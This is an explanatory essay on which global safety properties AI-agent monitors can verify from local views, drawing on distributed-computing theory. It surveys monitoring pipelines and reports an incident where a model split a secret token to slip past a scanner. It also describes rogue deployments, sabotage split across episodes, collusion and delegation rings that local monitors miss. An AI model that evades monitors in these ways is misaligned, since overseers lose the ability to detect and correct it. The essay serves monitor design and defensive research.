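# Which Global Safety Properties Monitors Can Verify from Local Views of AI Agents' Behavior

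## What a monitor sees, and the theory of local checking

Monitoring AI agents means reading what they do to catch behavior that the people running them would not accept. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as those for running commands, editing files and sending messages. One run of an agent, from start to end, is an *episode*. The record of that run, including messages, tool calls, results and any written reasoning, is a *transcript*. A *monitor* is a person or program that reads part of the record and either accepts it or raises an alarm. Large AI companies run far too many agents for any one monitor to read everything, so each monitor judges a small piece, and it is not obvious what can be concluded about the agents as a group from the combined verdicts.

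Decades ago, computer scientists studied a similar problem in networks where each machine can inspect only its neighbors. They worked out which conditions on the whole network these machines can check, and what extra data would let them check the others. Applying this theory to AI agents is an extrapolation, because the papers on it deal with networks and the AI companies' accounts of their monitoring do not use it.

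### Current practice

Most monitoring happens after the agents have acted, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Separate AI models read transcripts of what the agents did and flag some as suspicious. Human reviewers then judge the flagged cases and decide how to respond. The companies worry most that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, will use its access to safety research or model training to sabotage that work.

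Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives detailed numbers for one such pipeline, which uses two monitors built on Claude Opus 4.6. The first reads only the agent's output, including its reasoning, and covers all traffic on the most common agent software. The second also reads the prompt the agent was answering. It covers a 25% sample of the exchanges in which an agent on that software used a tool, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and whatever the first monitor flagged. It flags about 1% of what it reads. A second stage then discards 95% of those flags, a summarizing tool picks the most worrying of the rest, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week.

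Both large developers tightened their monitoring over the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass doubtful cases to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) extends offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and adds a classifier for cybersecurity evaluations that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs.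 Anthropic conceded that its earlier work had not covered evaluations, for which it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well this monitoring works. The companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they write to contain the sort of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts survive the later filters and reach a person. The April report does include a trial of this later stage, but a very small one, in which staff slipped five attack transcripts into a day's traffic and four reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags everything employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the blatant cases.

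### Acceptable parts, unacceptable whole

Even a monitor that judged each piece of behavior correctly could miss something that no single piece contains. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt when it detected an authentication token, a secret string that grants access. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never received the complete token. OpenAI concluded that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It paused the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it unfolds.

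That repair widens the view from one action to one episode, but some risks extend further. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent evaluator METR defined a "rogue deployment" as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It judged that agents inside the leading companies plausibly could have started a small one at that time, though not a highly robust one. Whether agents form a rogue deployment depends on the whole set and on what people outside it know. Anthropic describes a similar possibility in its April report, where a coherently misaligned model might take small actions at one time to enable something more consequential later, in a different context.

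Showing everything to one monitor costs more and can make it miss more attacks. On the hard portion of MonitorBench, a set of test transcripts for monitors, Anthropic's reasoning monitor caught 87% of attacks. It caught 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript were placed before the attack, and 32% when another 200,000 were added after it. The test had only 20 transcripts, and Anthropic considers the last condition less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times within one transcript. On a different internal test set, the detection rate was 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens before the attack, so added length does not always reduce detection.

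The *local view* is the part of the record that one monitor reads before giving its verdict. The *interaction graph* represents the deployment as nodes joined by edges. Each node is an action or an episode, and an edge joins two nodes when one follows the other, delegates work to it or passes it data. A *global property* is a condition on the whole graph, and a single view may not be enough to determine whether it holds.

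### One alarm is enough

In the theory, every node of a network runs the same small program. The program reads the data at its own node and at nodes nearby, then outputs accept or reject. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud (2016), in *Survey of Distributed Decision*, define the verdict on the whole as the logical conjunction of the local ones:

global verdict = accept, if and only if every node accepts.

A single node's rejection rejects the whole. Under this rule, a program *decides* a property if every node accepts whenever the property holds and at least one node rejects whenever it doesn't.

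Graph coloring is the standard example of a global condition that nodes can check this way. Each node has a color, and a coloring is proper if no edge joins two nodes of the same color. This condition covers the entire graph, but each node only has to compare its color with its neighbors' colors and reject if any match, without any information about the rest of the graph. Every node accepts a proper coloring, and if the coloring is improper, some edge joins two nodes of the same color and both of them reject.

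A rule about AI agents can have this form. Suppose that each node is an episode, an edge means that one episode reviewed the other's output, and a node's color is the account under which the episode ran. The rule "No account reviews its own work" then requires a proper coloring, and a monitor that reads both ends of each review can enforce it across a deployment of any size, provided it can trust the account names. Local checks can miss violations of the rule "At most one agent anywhere holds the production password", because two holders in distant parts of the graph may each appear to comply.

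The wording of a property also matters, because the rule treats a property and its opposite differently. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud note that nodes can decide locally whether a coloring is proper, but deciding whether it is *improper* may require communication over long distances. If two neighbors anywhere share a color, every node must accept, including those too far away to detect it. Similarly, monitors can check locally that "no transcript contains a leaked password", but not that "some person approved this release", since a monitor reading a transcript without the approval cannot tell whether another transcript contains it.

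Company pipelines do not follow the one-alarm rule, and false alarms are the obvious reason. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless exchanges, and flags fall independently, a batch of 100 harmless exchanges draws at least one flag 63% of the time. Rejecting every flagged batch would then block most harmless batches, though real flags probably cluster, which would lower the figure. The second stage therefore discards most flags, but this risks missing real incidents. Anthropic describes two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster. The first-stage monitor flagged both, but the pipeline brought neither to a researcher, which in the theory's terms means that the whole passed even though a node had rejected.

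Sampling also weakens the one-alarm rule. If only one node in a graph would raise an alarm and monitors read a random quarter of the nodes, they miss the fault three times in four. A claim that relies on the rule therefore needs a monitor at every node and a way to ensure that any single alarm counts.

### Locally checkable labelings

In 1993 Naor and Stockmeyer defined *locally checkable labeling* problems, or LCLs, a class of problems that behave like coloring. In an LCL, each node of a graph must produce an output, such as a color or a mark of membership in some chosen set. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2021) explains that an algorithm can tell whether the outputs are correct by looking a constant distance around each node, one that stays the same however large the graph grows. The labels are the outputs being checked, not extra data added to help the check.

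Equivalently, an LCL is a problem that one can define with a finite list of permitted neighborhoods. The verifier looks up each neighborhood in the list, so checking a solution is easy even when finding one is hard.

This class seems to be a natural one that doesn't depend on the details of the 1993 wording. In *It does not matter how you define locally checkable labelings*, Cruciani, Das and colleagues (2026) restricted the definition to graphs in which every node has three edges, with no input data and only two kinds of rule: which marks may meet at a node and which may meet along an edge. They proved that any LCL can be translated into this narrow form and back, as long as the nodes have some way to break symmetry between them (roughly, to color the graph with a constant number of colors). They had expected the restrictions to eliminate the odder problems in the class.

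The theory of local checking fits agents imperfectly. The list of permitted neighborhoods can be finite only if each node has a bounded number of neighbors and its data come from a finite set. Transcripts are free text, so someone has to reduce them to a fixed set of categories before making the list. A memory file that hundreds of agents read and write is a node with hundreds of neighbors, and a monitor that must inspect all of them no longer has a small view.

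### Proof labeling schemes

Many conditions are not locally checkable. In Feuilloley's opening example, nodes cannot establish whether they form a path or a closed ring, because the middle of a long path looks the same as any stretch of a ring. They can if each node also carries its distance from one end of the path.

Korman, Kutten and Peleg generalized this remedy into the *proof labeling scheme*. In such a scheme, a procedure that may use knowledge of the whole graph writes a *label*, also called a certificate, for each node. Every node then runs a check that may use only local information. Together, the procedure and the check must meet two conditions.

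- *Completeness*: if the property holds, some labeling makes every node accept.
- *Soundness*: if the property fails, at least one node rejects, whatever the labels say.

In symbols, for a graph with its data *C*, a property *L*, labels *c* and a local check *A*:

*C* has property *L* ⇔ there is a *c* such that *A*(*C*, *c*, *v*) = accept at every node *v*.

Soundness is the demanding half. It covers every possible assignment of labels, including one that an adversary composed with the check in hand.

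Two quantities measure the resources a scheme needs. The *verification radius* is how many edges from its own node a monitor can see. In the original definition, a node reads its own data and label and its neighbors' labels, so the radius is 1. A later variant, the locally checkable proof, allows any constant radius and lets a node read all the data within it. The *label size*, a function of the number of nodes *n*, is the smallest number of bits per label that lets all nodes accept every correct graph with *n* nodes. For example, 20 bits are enough for each distance along a path of a million nodes. Label size matters because every property has a scheme if the labels can be large enough.

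Feuilloley recommends thinking of this as a contest between a *prover* and a *verifier*. The prover has unlimited computing power and writes the labels, trying to get them accepted whether or not the property holds. The verifier consists of many weak local checks, none of which has the full picture. If the scheme is sound, the prover's computing power does not help it gain acceptance when the property fails.

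This fits the situation of a company monitoring its own agents well. The agent is often more capable than its monitor. For example, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to monitor Mythos Preview, which it described as far beyond its earlier models in autonomous research and engineering. Nobody can yet read an agent's motives reliably, but a sound scheme doesn't require this, since it applies the same check whether an agent mislabels its work by mistake or to deceive.

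The idea came from *self-stabilizing* networks, where the concern was faults rather than adversaries. These networks are built to return to a correct state after any number of faults. Once such a network has settled, each node keeps comparing its memory with its neighbors', and a node that finds an inconsistency can trigger a reset. The labels are the notes that nodes keep in memory for this comparison.

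### From networks to agents

The table gives the translation between the two fields. No source cited here makes it.

| In the theory | In a deployment of AI agents |
| --- | --- |
| Node | An action or an episode |
| Edge | Time order, delegation, or data passed on |
| Prover | The agent, or several agents acting together |
| Verifier | The monitors |
| Neighborhood within the verification radius | A monitor's local view |
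| Certificate | A label that the agent emits with its work |
| Rejection at a node | An alarm |

The theory fits AI agents only loosely, because it assumes that the prover writes only the labels and that the graph and the data at each node are true. But an agent writes much of its own transcript. A log of tool calls kept by the surrounding software is close to the theory's trusted data, whereas the agent's account of why it made those calls is not, so a scheme that trusts both is unsound.

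The theory also assumes that a verifier never misreads its local view, but real monitors sometimes do. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor that reads only the agent's output flagged 72% of single synthetic passages of misaligned reasoning. If the theory shows that local views of a certain size cannot certify a property, a more capable monitor with the same view cannot certify it either. But when the theory shows that such views are enough, the guarantee holds only to the extent that each monitor reads its own view correctly.

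## Stating the property and the monitor's view precisely

A worry such as "the agents might be colluding" must be stated as a condition on the interaction graph before anyone can tell whether local views are enough to check it. This requires choosing what the nodes and edges are, which data at each node the monitor may trust, and how far from its own node the monitor reads.

### A deployment of twelve episodes

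Suppose three agents, A, B and C, maintain a piece of software, and each runs for four episodes, numbered from 0. Each agent keeps private notes from one episode to the next. The agents can't message each other, but they share a folder. Episode C0 writes test results that A2 reads. A1 writes a plan that B2 reads, and B2 writes a build script that C3 runs.

With episodes as nodes, this graph has 12 nodes and 12 edges. Nine edges connect an episode to the same agent's next one, and three represent shared files. The path A1 → B2 → C3 suggests that A's plan could have influenced what C ran. But if B2 wrote the script before opening the plan, the plan could not have influenced C along this path. The episode graph is the same whichever came first. A graph of actions would show the order, but at 50 actions per episode it would have 600 nodes.

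The graph has no edges for channels missing from the list used to build it. If the agents can also see each other's running processes, information can pass between them without any edge in the graph. At each node, the monitor can trust both the contents of the shared files and the log of tool calls.

At radius 0, the monitor at B2 reads only B2. At radius 1, it also reads B1, B3, A1 and C3, but a monitor that must decide as soon as B2 ends gets only B1 and A1, because B3 and C3 haven't run yet. At radius 3, it reads all 12 episodes, so this small example overstates how much a local monitor can read. In a deployment with thousands of episodes, radius 3 may cover very little.

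| Monitor | What it reads around B2 | What it can establish | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-action | The single call that writes the script | Whether B may write to that file | Everything B2 did before the call |
| Per-transcript | All of B2 | The order of B2's actions, and running totals within B2 | How A1 arrived at the plan, and what C3 did with the script |
| Cross-transcript | A1, B2 and C3 | The whole route from plan to execution | Anything that depends on runs that never happened |

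Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, measured the difference between checking each action separately and keeping a running total. They gave an agent a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose overall. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although the rules permitted each action. It still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented all of these failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs, as expected, since it enforces the limit that the agent was breaking.

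### Properties of one trace and properties of many

The last cell of the table, on runs that never happened, describes a harder limit than the others. The theory behind this limit comes from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models one execution of a system as a *trace*, a sequence of states, and the system as the set *T* of all traces it can produce. An agent's transcript is roughly a trace.

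A *trace property* is a set *P* of acceptable traces. One of their examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single offending trace is enough to prove a violation. A *hyperproperty* is a set **H** of acceptable systems, which makes it a set of sets of traces. In symbols:

*T* satisfies the trace property *P* if *T* ⊆ *P*.

*T* satisfies the hyperproperty **H** if *T* ∈ **H**.

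A small change in wording can determine whether a rule is a trace property or a hyperproperty. "The mean response time in each execution is below one second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all executions is below one second" is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

Pandey and colleagues apply this to AI agents using the example of a scheduling assistant. The assistant may disclose which calendar slots are free but not why the others are busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot holds a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free in both runs, so either offer is fine by itself. But only the secret reason differs between the runs, so the change in the offer leaks something about that reason.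 The assistant broke a rule about pairs of runs, which requires the disclosure to be the same whenever the request and the permitted facts are the same.

Any single run satisfies this rule, because a run always agrees with itself. So a monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation, however capable it is. Pandey and colleagues tested this with nine language models as judges. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked the leaking runs, and the ninth blocked them about as rarely as it blocked harmless ones. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and one, Llama-4-Maverick, flagged it in 17.

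Asking a model to imagine the missing run doesn't seem to help. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had monitors judge whether an assistant had given a user some other customer's data, using cases built so that a single transcript contained no clue. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean cases accepted) was 50.4% when they imagined a second run and 90.0% when they got a real one and a rule for comparing the two.

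The comparison needs a second run that differs only in the secret, and a log of ordinary traffic rarely contains one. Pandey and colleagues list the alternatives as accepting false alarms or auditing the agent offline with matched inputs. A developer can also prevent the leak by withholding the secret from the step that writes the disclosure.

A guard that blocks some runs removes traces from the system, which never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that randomly chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the program is narrowed so that it always outputs the secret bit, its output reveals the secret. So a filter that makes every remaining transcript look better could, in principle, make the whole set more revealing.

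What counts as one trace is a modeling choice. If we merge the logs of all 12 episodes into a single trace of the deployment, a rule that compares A1 with C3 becomes a trace property, and one monitor with the merged log can check it. Merging doesn't help check the calendar rule, because the run needed for comparison isn't in any log.

### What a finite record can settle

Deployments have no fixed end, so a monitor always judges an unfinished record. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, call a property *monitorable* if every finite observation has some finite extension after which either every continuation satisfies the property or every continuation violates it. The rule "No transcript contains a leaked password" is monitorable because, whatever has happened so far, a later leak would permanently violate it.

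Their example of a property that fails the test is "always, eventually *a*", which means that some event *a* must keep recurring forever. A version for agents would be "People never stop reviewing the shared folder." No monitor can ever reach a verdict on this property, because however long the record grows, reviews might continue forever or the latest one might have been the last. The rule "Someone reviews the folder every 24 hours" avoids this problem, because a monitor can report a violation as soon as 24 hours pass without a review.

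Some of these rules can be checked only once an episode ends. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a program checks each proposed tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. It can't enforce "every search must eventually be followed by a citation" this way, because a citation may still come until the episode ends. The program therefore checks such rules afterwards, when it is too late to block anything.

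Monitorability is a weak guarantee. It means that some continuation of the run would settle the verdict, but the actual continuation may not. Hyperproperties are harder to monitor. One bad pair of runs refutes a rule about all pairs, but observation alone never confirms such a rule, because the system might still produce a run the monitor hasn't seen. Stucki and colleagues proved that observation can neither confirm nor refute many rules of the form "for every run there exists a different run that matches it". A later run may match one that has no match so far, or may have no match itself.

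Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) offer a partial solution in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*. The person who writes the rule also supplies a function that constructs the comparison runs, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for them. The monitor can prove that a partner is missing only if the function covers every run that could be one. That seems feasible for a data structure with a precise specification, but it would be hard for a language model.

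### Why hyperproperty monitors keep old transcripts

A monitor for a trace property can usually discard a transcript after judging it. A monitor for a hyperproperty generally can't, because the next transcript may conflict with an earlier one. It has to be a *stateful monitor*, which keeps evidence from earlier transcripts and uses it to judge new ones. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes existing agent defenses as limited to a single session and introduces a benchmark for detectors that carry a bounded amount of state between sessions.

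The simplest stateful monitor stores every transcript and compares each new one with all the earlier ones. That takes 66 comparisons for 12 episodes and about 500 billion for a million.

How much a monitor must store depends on the property. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, point out that if all traces must agree on some feature, the monitor can keep the first trace and compare every later one with it, so memory doesn't grow with the number of traces. A rule about distance from a fixed baseline has the same form. But if traces that agree on *p* must also agree on *q*, the monitor has to store a *q* for every *p* that occurs. For example, to check that customers who send the same request get the same answer, a monitor must keep an answer for every distinct request.

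Compressing the archive of traces can make it harder to check. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) compares two ways of storing traces. Merging their shared beginnings produces a tree, and the working memory needed to check a fixed rule grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. Merging shared endings as well saves more space, but checking rules that mix "for every run" with "there exists a run" can then become PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems that hard.

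### Drift

The formal statements of drift, sabotage and collusion that follow adapt these ideas to agents; they are not standard definitions. For drift, let *P*ₜ be the distribution of an agent's behavior in episode *t* on a fixed set of tasks, sorted into a fixed list of categories. The property is:

*d*(*P*ₜ, *P*₀) < *D* for every episode *t*.

Here *d* is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a single observation always tells them apart. The statement covers behavior, not goals, and the tasks have to stay fixed because an agent's behavior also changes when its tasks do.

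Suppose agent A asks permission before 80% of risky actions in episode 0 and takes the rest without asking. The share it asks about drops by ten percentage points in each later episode, so by episode 3 it is 50%, a distance of 0.3 from the start. If *D* is 0.25, the agent has drifted too far. A monitor that compares only neighboring episodes and raises an alarm at 0.15 accepts every step, because each step is a distance of 0.1.

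Measuring the distance also takes many reruns, because *P*ₜ is a distribution and each transcript is one sample from it. According to Xu's analysis, telling "no difference" from "a distance of at least ε" takes a number of reruns proportional to 1/ε² in each condition, which is on the order of 100 for a distance of 0.1 and 10,000 for 0.01.

A monitor's results depend heavily on the choice of categories. Pandey and colleagues initially found an apparent secret signal in Claude Sonnet 4.6's scheduling offers because their software was counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ between the two conditions. The apparent signal held up across random seeds, even though the offered slots were identical in both conditions. Broader categories can catch more leaks but also raise more false alarms. In Xu's experiments, monitors that compared only the requested field between two runs caught 1.4%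 of the leaks that occurred elsewhere in the response. Monitors that checked for any difference caught 90.4% of those leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

### Sabotage in parts

Let *h*(*x*) = 1 if an object *x* is harmful and 0 if it is not. Sabotage spread over several episodes produces parts *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ such that

*h*(*x*ᵢ) = 0 for every part, but *h*(join(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ)) = 1.

The property to enforce is that *h* is 0 for every object that some node assembles. In the deployment above, A1's plan could include an address for backups, B2's script could copy a database to whatever address the plan contains, and C3 could run the script on customer data. Each step looks harmless by itself, but together the three steps send customer data to whoever controls the address.

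Twelve files can form 4,083 combinations of two or more, which is too many for anyone to want to judge them all. The graph's edges narrow the list to the combinations that some episode made. The definition leaves out intent, so it treats accidents and deliberate plots alike, which is probably right for a monitor that can't tell them apart.

This is a fact about one history, unlike drift. A complete record of the deployment contains the violation, and a reader who reconstructs what C3 ran and judges it correctly can prove that the violation occurred.

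### Collusion, stated two ways

According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), collusion usually means a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a shared benefit at someone else's expense. Agreement and intention don't appear in a log of tool calls, so the paper defines collusion by the agents' actions and the information channels between them. This suggests two separate conditions for a monitor to check.

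The statistical condition concerns the agents' choices. Let *X* be a choice that A makes, *Y* a choice that C makes, and *Z* everything the two may legitimately share, such as instructions or public prices. The agents are independent if

P(*X*, *Y* | *Z*) = P(*X* | *Z*) · P(*Y* | *Z*).

The structural condition is that the graph contains no forbidden information path, which is a path from one agent's episode to the other's or from a third episode to both. In the deployment above, C0 is such a third episode. Its test results reach A3 through A2 and reach C3 through C's own notes. If A3 and C3 then make the same choice, the test results alone may explain it.

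Dependence belongs to a distribution, so no single record proves or refutes it. Suppose that A and C each approve or reject a proposal, and each approves half the time. Independent agents give the same answer in 50% of cases, and agents that coordinate imperfectly might do so in 90%. One record in which both approve could come from either pair, and so could one in which they differ. Xu gives the general limit. If *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the distributions of records under good and bad behavior, every monitor that reads one record obeys

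balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · *d*(*P*₀, *P*₁),

where *d* is again the total variation distance. In this example *d* is 0.4, so no monitor can exceed 70%, and the crude rule "raise an alarm if they agree" already reaches that. More records help. Ten agreements in a row would happen about once in 1,000 times with independent agents and about one time in three with the coordinating pair. That is strong evidence, though still not proof.

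A path, by contrast, is a fact about the graph. A complete log is enough to determine whether B2 read A1's file, without any statistics.

Neither condition implies the other. Two agents may read the same file and still choose independently, and dependence can appear where nobody recorded a channel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms with no explicit means of communication. The algorithms could still observe each other's prices, and if observed prices count as edges, the graph contains a path. So the absence of a path is good evidence of independence only if the graph includes every channel and *Z* covers what the agents share from the start, which is nearly everything for two copies of one model.

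### Temporal-logic monitors

Working tools exist for checking rules about a single trace. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents one called TRAC. A labeler, which can be a language model, reads each step of an agent's run and marks which statements from a fixed list are true, such as "payment confirmed" or "product shipped". A conventional program then checks these labels against rules written in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

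After each step, the program rewrites the rule into whatever remains to be satisfied. For example, if the rule is "not shipped until paid" and a step contains the payment, the rule becomes true and the verdict is "satisfied". If the step contains a shipment and no payment, the rule becomes false and the verdict is "violated". Otherwise the rule carries over unchanged and the verdict stays open. Alamdari and colleagues proved that these verdicts are final if the labels are perfect.

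In tests on logs of agents in three simulated environments (truck logistics, cooking and science experiments), TRAC with small language models as labelers found violations more accurately than the largest models did when they judged the logs directly. Giving the judging models perfect labels didn't reliably improve their accuracy, so their errors seem to come from reasoning about order over time. The comparison favors TRAC somewhat, because the correct answers used for scoring came from TRAC with perfect labels.

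TRAC's rules apply to one trace at a time, so they can't express drift from a baseline or statistical dependence. They can express a known recipe for sabotage if someone merges the transcripts into one trace and names the steps in advance, but they can express "any combination of harmless parts that turns out to be harmful" only if the labeler makes that judgment. For information paths, the labeler would need a statement such as "this file derives from A's work", and some mechanism would have to carry that fact from file to file.

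The propositions are also coarse. "Approved" is true or false and doesn't specify what was approved. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer logic with variables and time limits, which can require that every deletion of an object follows an approval for the same object. It applies five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Each rule requires some earlier approval for a type of risky action. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs.

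AgentDojo's records limited these results, not the logic. The records contain no approvals, so "no risky action without approval" became "no risky action", which a keyword filter would have checked just as well. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also moves money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

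## Testing whether a property can be checked without labels

Labels add work, because agents have to emit them and someone has to stop the agents from faking them. It makes sense to find out whether monitors can check the property from the record alone before designing any labels. The usual way to prove that they can't is to construct a deployment that breaks the rule but in which each monitor reads something it could also have read in a deployment that follows the rule.

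### The indistinguishability test

Fix the property and how far each monitor sees. Then look for a bad whole *B* and a collection of good wholes *G*₁, …, *G*ₘ such that

every local view in *B* also occurs in at least one *G*ᵢ.

If these exist, no deterministic local check can decide the property. A check that never raises a false alarm must accept every view that occurs in any good whole. Every view in *B* occurs in some good whole, and a deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same view, so it accepts *B* at every node.

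Two views count as the same only if they agree on everything the monitor reads, including names, times and file contents. Adding a trustworthy field to the log can therefore change the result of the test.

Conversely, if no such counterexample exists, every bad whole contains at least one view that occurs in no good whole. Monitors that can recognize these views can decide the property by rejecting exactly those. For example, monitors can check the rule "No account reviews its own work" because a self-review shows the same account at both ends of an edge, and no compliant deployment contains that view.

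Different views of *B* can match different good wholes, so *B* doesn't have to resemble any one of them overall. The calendar rule fails in this way because each run of the leaking assistant could have come from some assistant that doesn't leak, but no single non-leaking assistant would produce both runs.

### Paths and rings

The path-and-ring example from Feuilloley fails this test. Identical nodes can't accept every path and reject every ring, because a node in the middle of a long path has the same local view as a node in a ring.

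Unique identifiers don't help, even though they give every node in the ring a different view. An example is a ring of six nodes, numbered 1 to 6 in order with 6 joined back to 1, in which each node sees only itself and its neighbors.

1. Cut the link between 6 and 1. The result is a path *P*, which runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 have the same neighbors in *P* as in the ring.
2. Cut the link between 3 and 4 instead. The result is a path *Q*, which runs 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3. Nodes 5, 6, 1 and 2 have the same neighbors in *Q* as in the ring.
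3. Every node's view in the ring therefore occurs in *P* or in *Q*.
4. A correct check must reject the ring at some node. If that node is 6, which sees 5 and 1, then node 6 also rejects in *Q*, where it sees the same thing. If it is node 3, the false alarm occurs in *P*.

Neither path would be enough alone, because each cut changes the views of two nodes.

With a wider view, the same problem still occurs in larger rings. A monitor with radius *t* sees 2*t* + 1 nodes of a ring. If the ring has at least 2*t* + 2 nodes, at least one is outside this view, and cutting a link at that node gives a path that contains the same view. So the monitor can recognize a ring only if it sees all of it.

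Accepting rings and rejecting paths is much easier than the reverse, because the nodes at the ends of a path can reject. A similar asymmetry appears when nodes carry labels. *Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors* (Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2026) uses only three distinct labels to certify that a graph contains a ring, whereas the number needed to certify that it contains none grows with the size of the graph.

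Identifiers don't help nodes decide a large class of properties locally. A property is *hereditary* if every connected part of a good whole is also good, as with proper colorings and graphs without rings. Fraigniaud, Halldórsson and Korman (2012) proved in *On the Impact of Identifiers on Local Decision* that if nodes can decide a hereditary property locally with identifiers, they can also do so without them. This result does not extend to all properties, although they conjectured that it would. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud describe an odd counterexample in which each node simulates a program for a number of steps equal to its identifier. Giving every agent a unique name will rarely make a property locally checkable, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

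### A ring of delegations

None of these papers discusses AI agents, but the path-and-ring argument also applies to the rule "Every delegated task traces back to a human." Each node is an agent working on a task, and an edge joins it to whoever delegated the task. In a compliant chain, a person gives a task to an agent, which passes part of it to another agent, and so on.

Suppose an agent starts work that nobody requested and delegates part of it. The work passes through nine more agents, and the last one sends a request back to the first. If the log keeps only each agent's latest delegator, all ten agents have a delegator on record, even though none of the requests came from a person.

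If each monitor reads three handoffs in each direction, it sees seven of the ring's ten agents, and each of the seven has a delegator. It would see the same thing in the middle of a valid chain where a person gave the task to an agent outside its view, so a monitor that rejects this view would also reject valid work. Reading five handoffs in each direction would expose this ring, but not a ring of twenty agents.

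A stricter rule can avoid the problem. "Every task comes from a human within three handoffs" is locally checkable, since a monitor can follow the record back three steps and reject if it hasn't reached a person. But this rule also rejects longer chains that are legitimate. Trustworthy timestamps would also expose the ring, because each agent would have to receive its task later than the agent before it, which is impossible in a loop. Without the stricter rule or trustworthy timestamps, the agents need a label such as the number of handoffs since the human.

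Sending every monitor's verdict to a central program doesn't necessarily solve this. If the monitors' reports omit the agents' names, a valid chain of 30 agents produces the same collection of reports as a valid chain of 20 plus a separate ring of 10, because each view from the ring looks like one from the middle of a chain. Including the names lets the central program follow the links and find the ring, but it is then reading the whole graph.

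The result is different if the graph is known to be connected. A connected graph has no rings exactly when it has one fewer edge than it has nodes, so a central program can check for rings by adding up the edge counts that the nodes report. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud cite a proof that these reports must be at least ⌈log₂ Δ⌉ − 1 bits long when nodes have up to Δ neighbors (for even Δ), which is roughly the length needed to state a node's number of edges. But separate teams of agents don't form a connected graph, so this count would be of little use for delegation.

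### At most one episode used the key

The rule "At most one episode used the signing key" also fails the test. Suppose two episodes in a deployment, U and V, both used the key and are more than 2*t* edges apart, so no monitor with radius *t* can see both. Two altered copies of this deployment would comply with the rule, one in which only U used the key and one in which only V did. Every view in the violating deployment occurs in one of these copies, so no deterministic local check can accept both copies and reject the violating deployment.

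Fraigniaud, Korman and Peleg (2010), in *Local Distributed Decision*, studied this problem with leaders instead of keys. Each node is marked as a leader or not, and at most one node may be a leader. The server that issues an actual key could count its uses. The problem is harder for events that no single server records, such as two agents each deciding to act as coordinator.

Randomness helps to some extent. In the check that Fraigniaud and colleagues propose, every episode that didn't use the key accepts, and every episode that did accepts with probability *p*. If nobody used the key, the check is always right. If one episode did, it is right with probability *p*. If two or more did, all of them accept with probability at most *p*², so the check is right with probability at least 1 − *p*². The two guarantees are equal when

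*p* = 1 − *p*², which gives *p* = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

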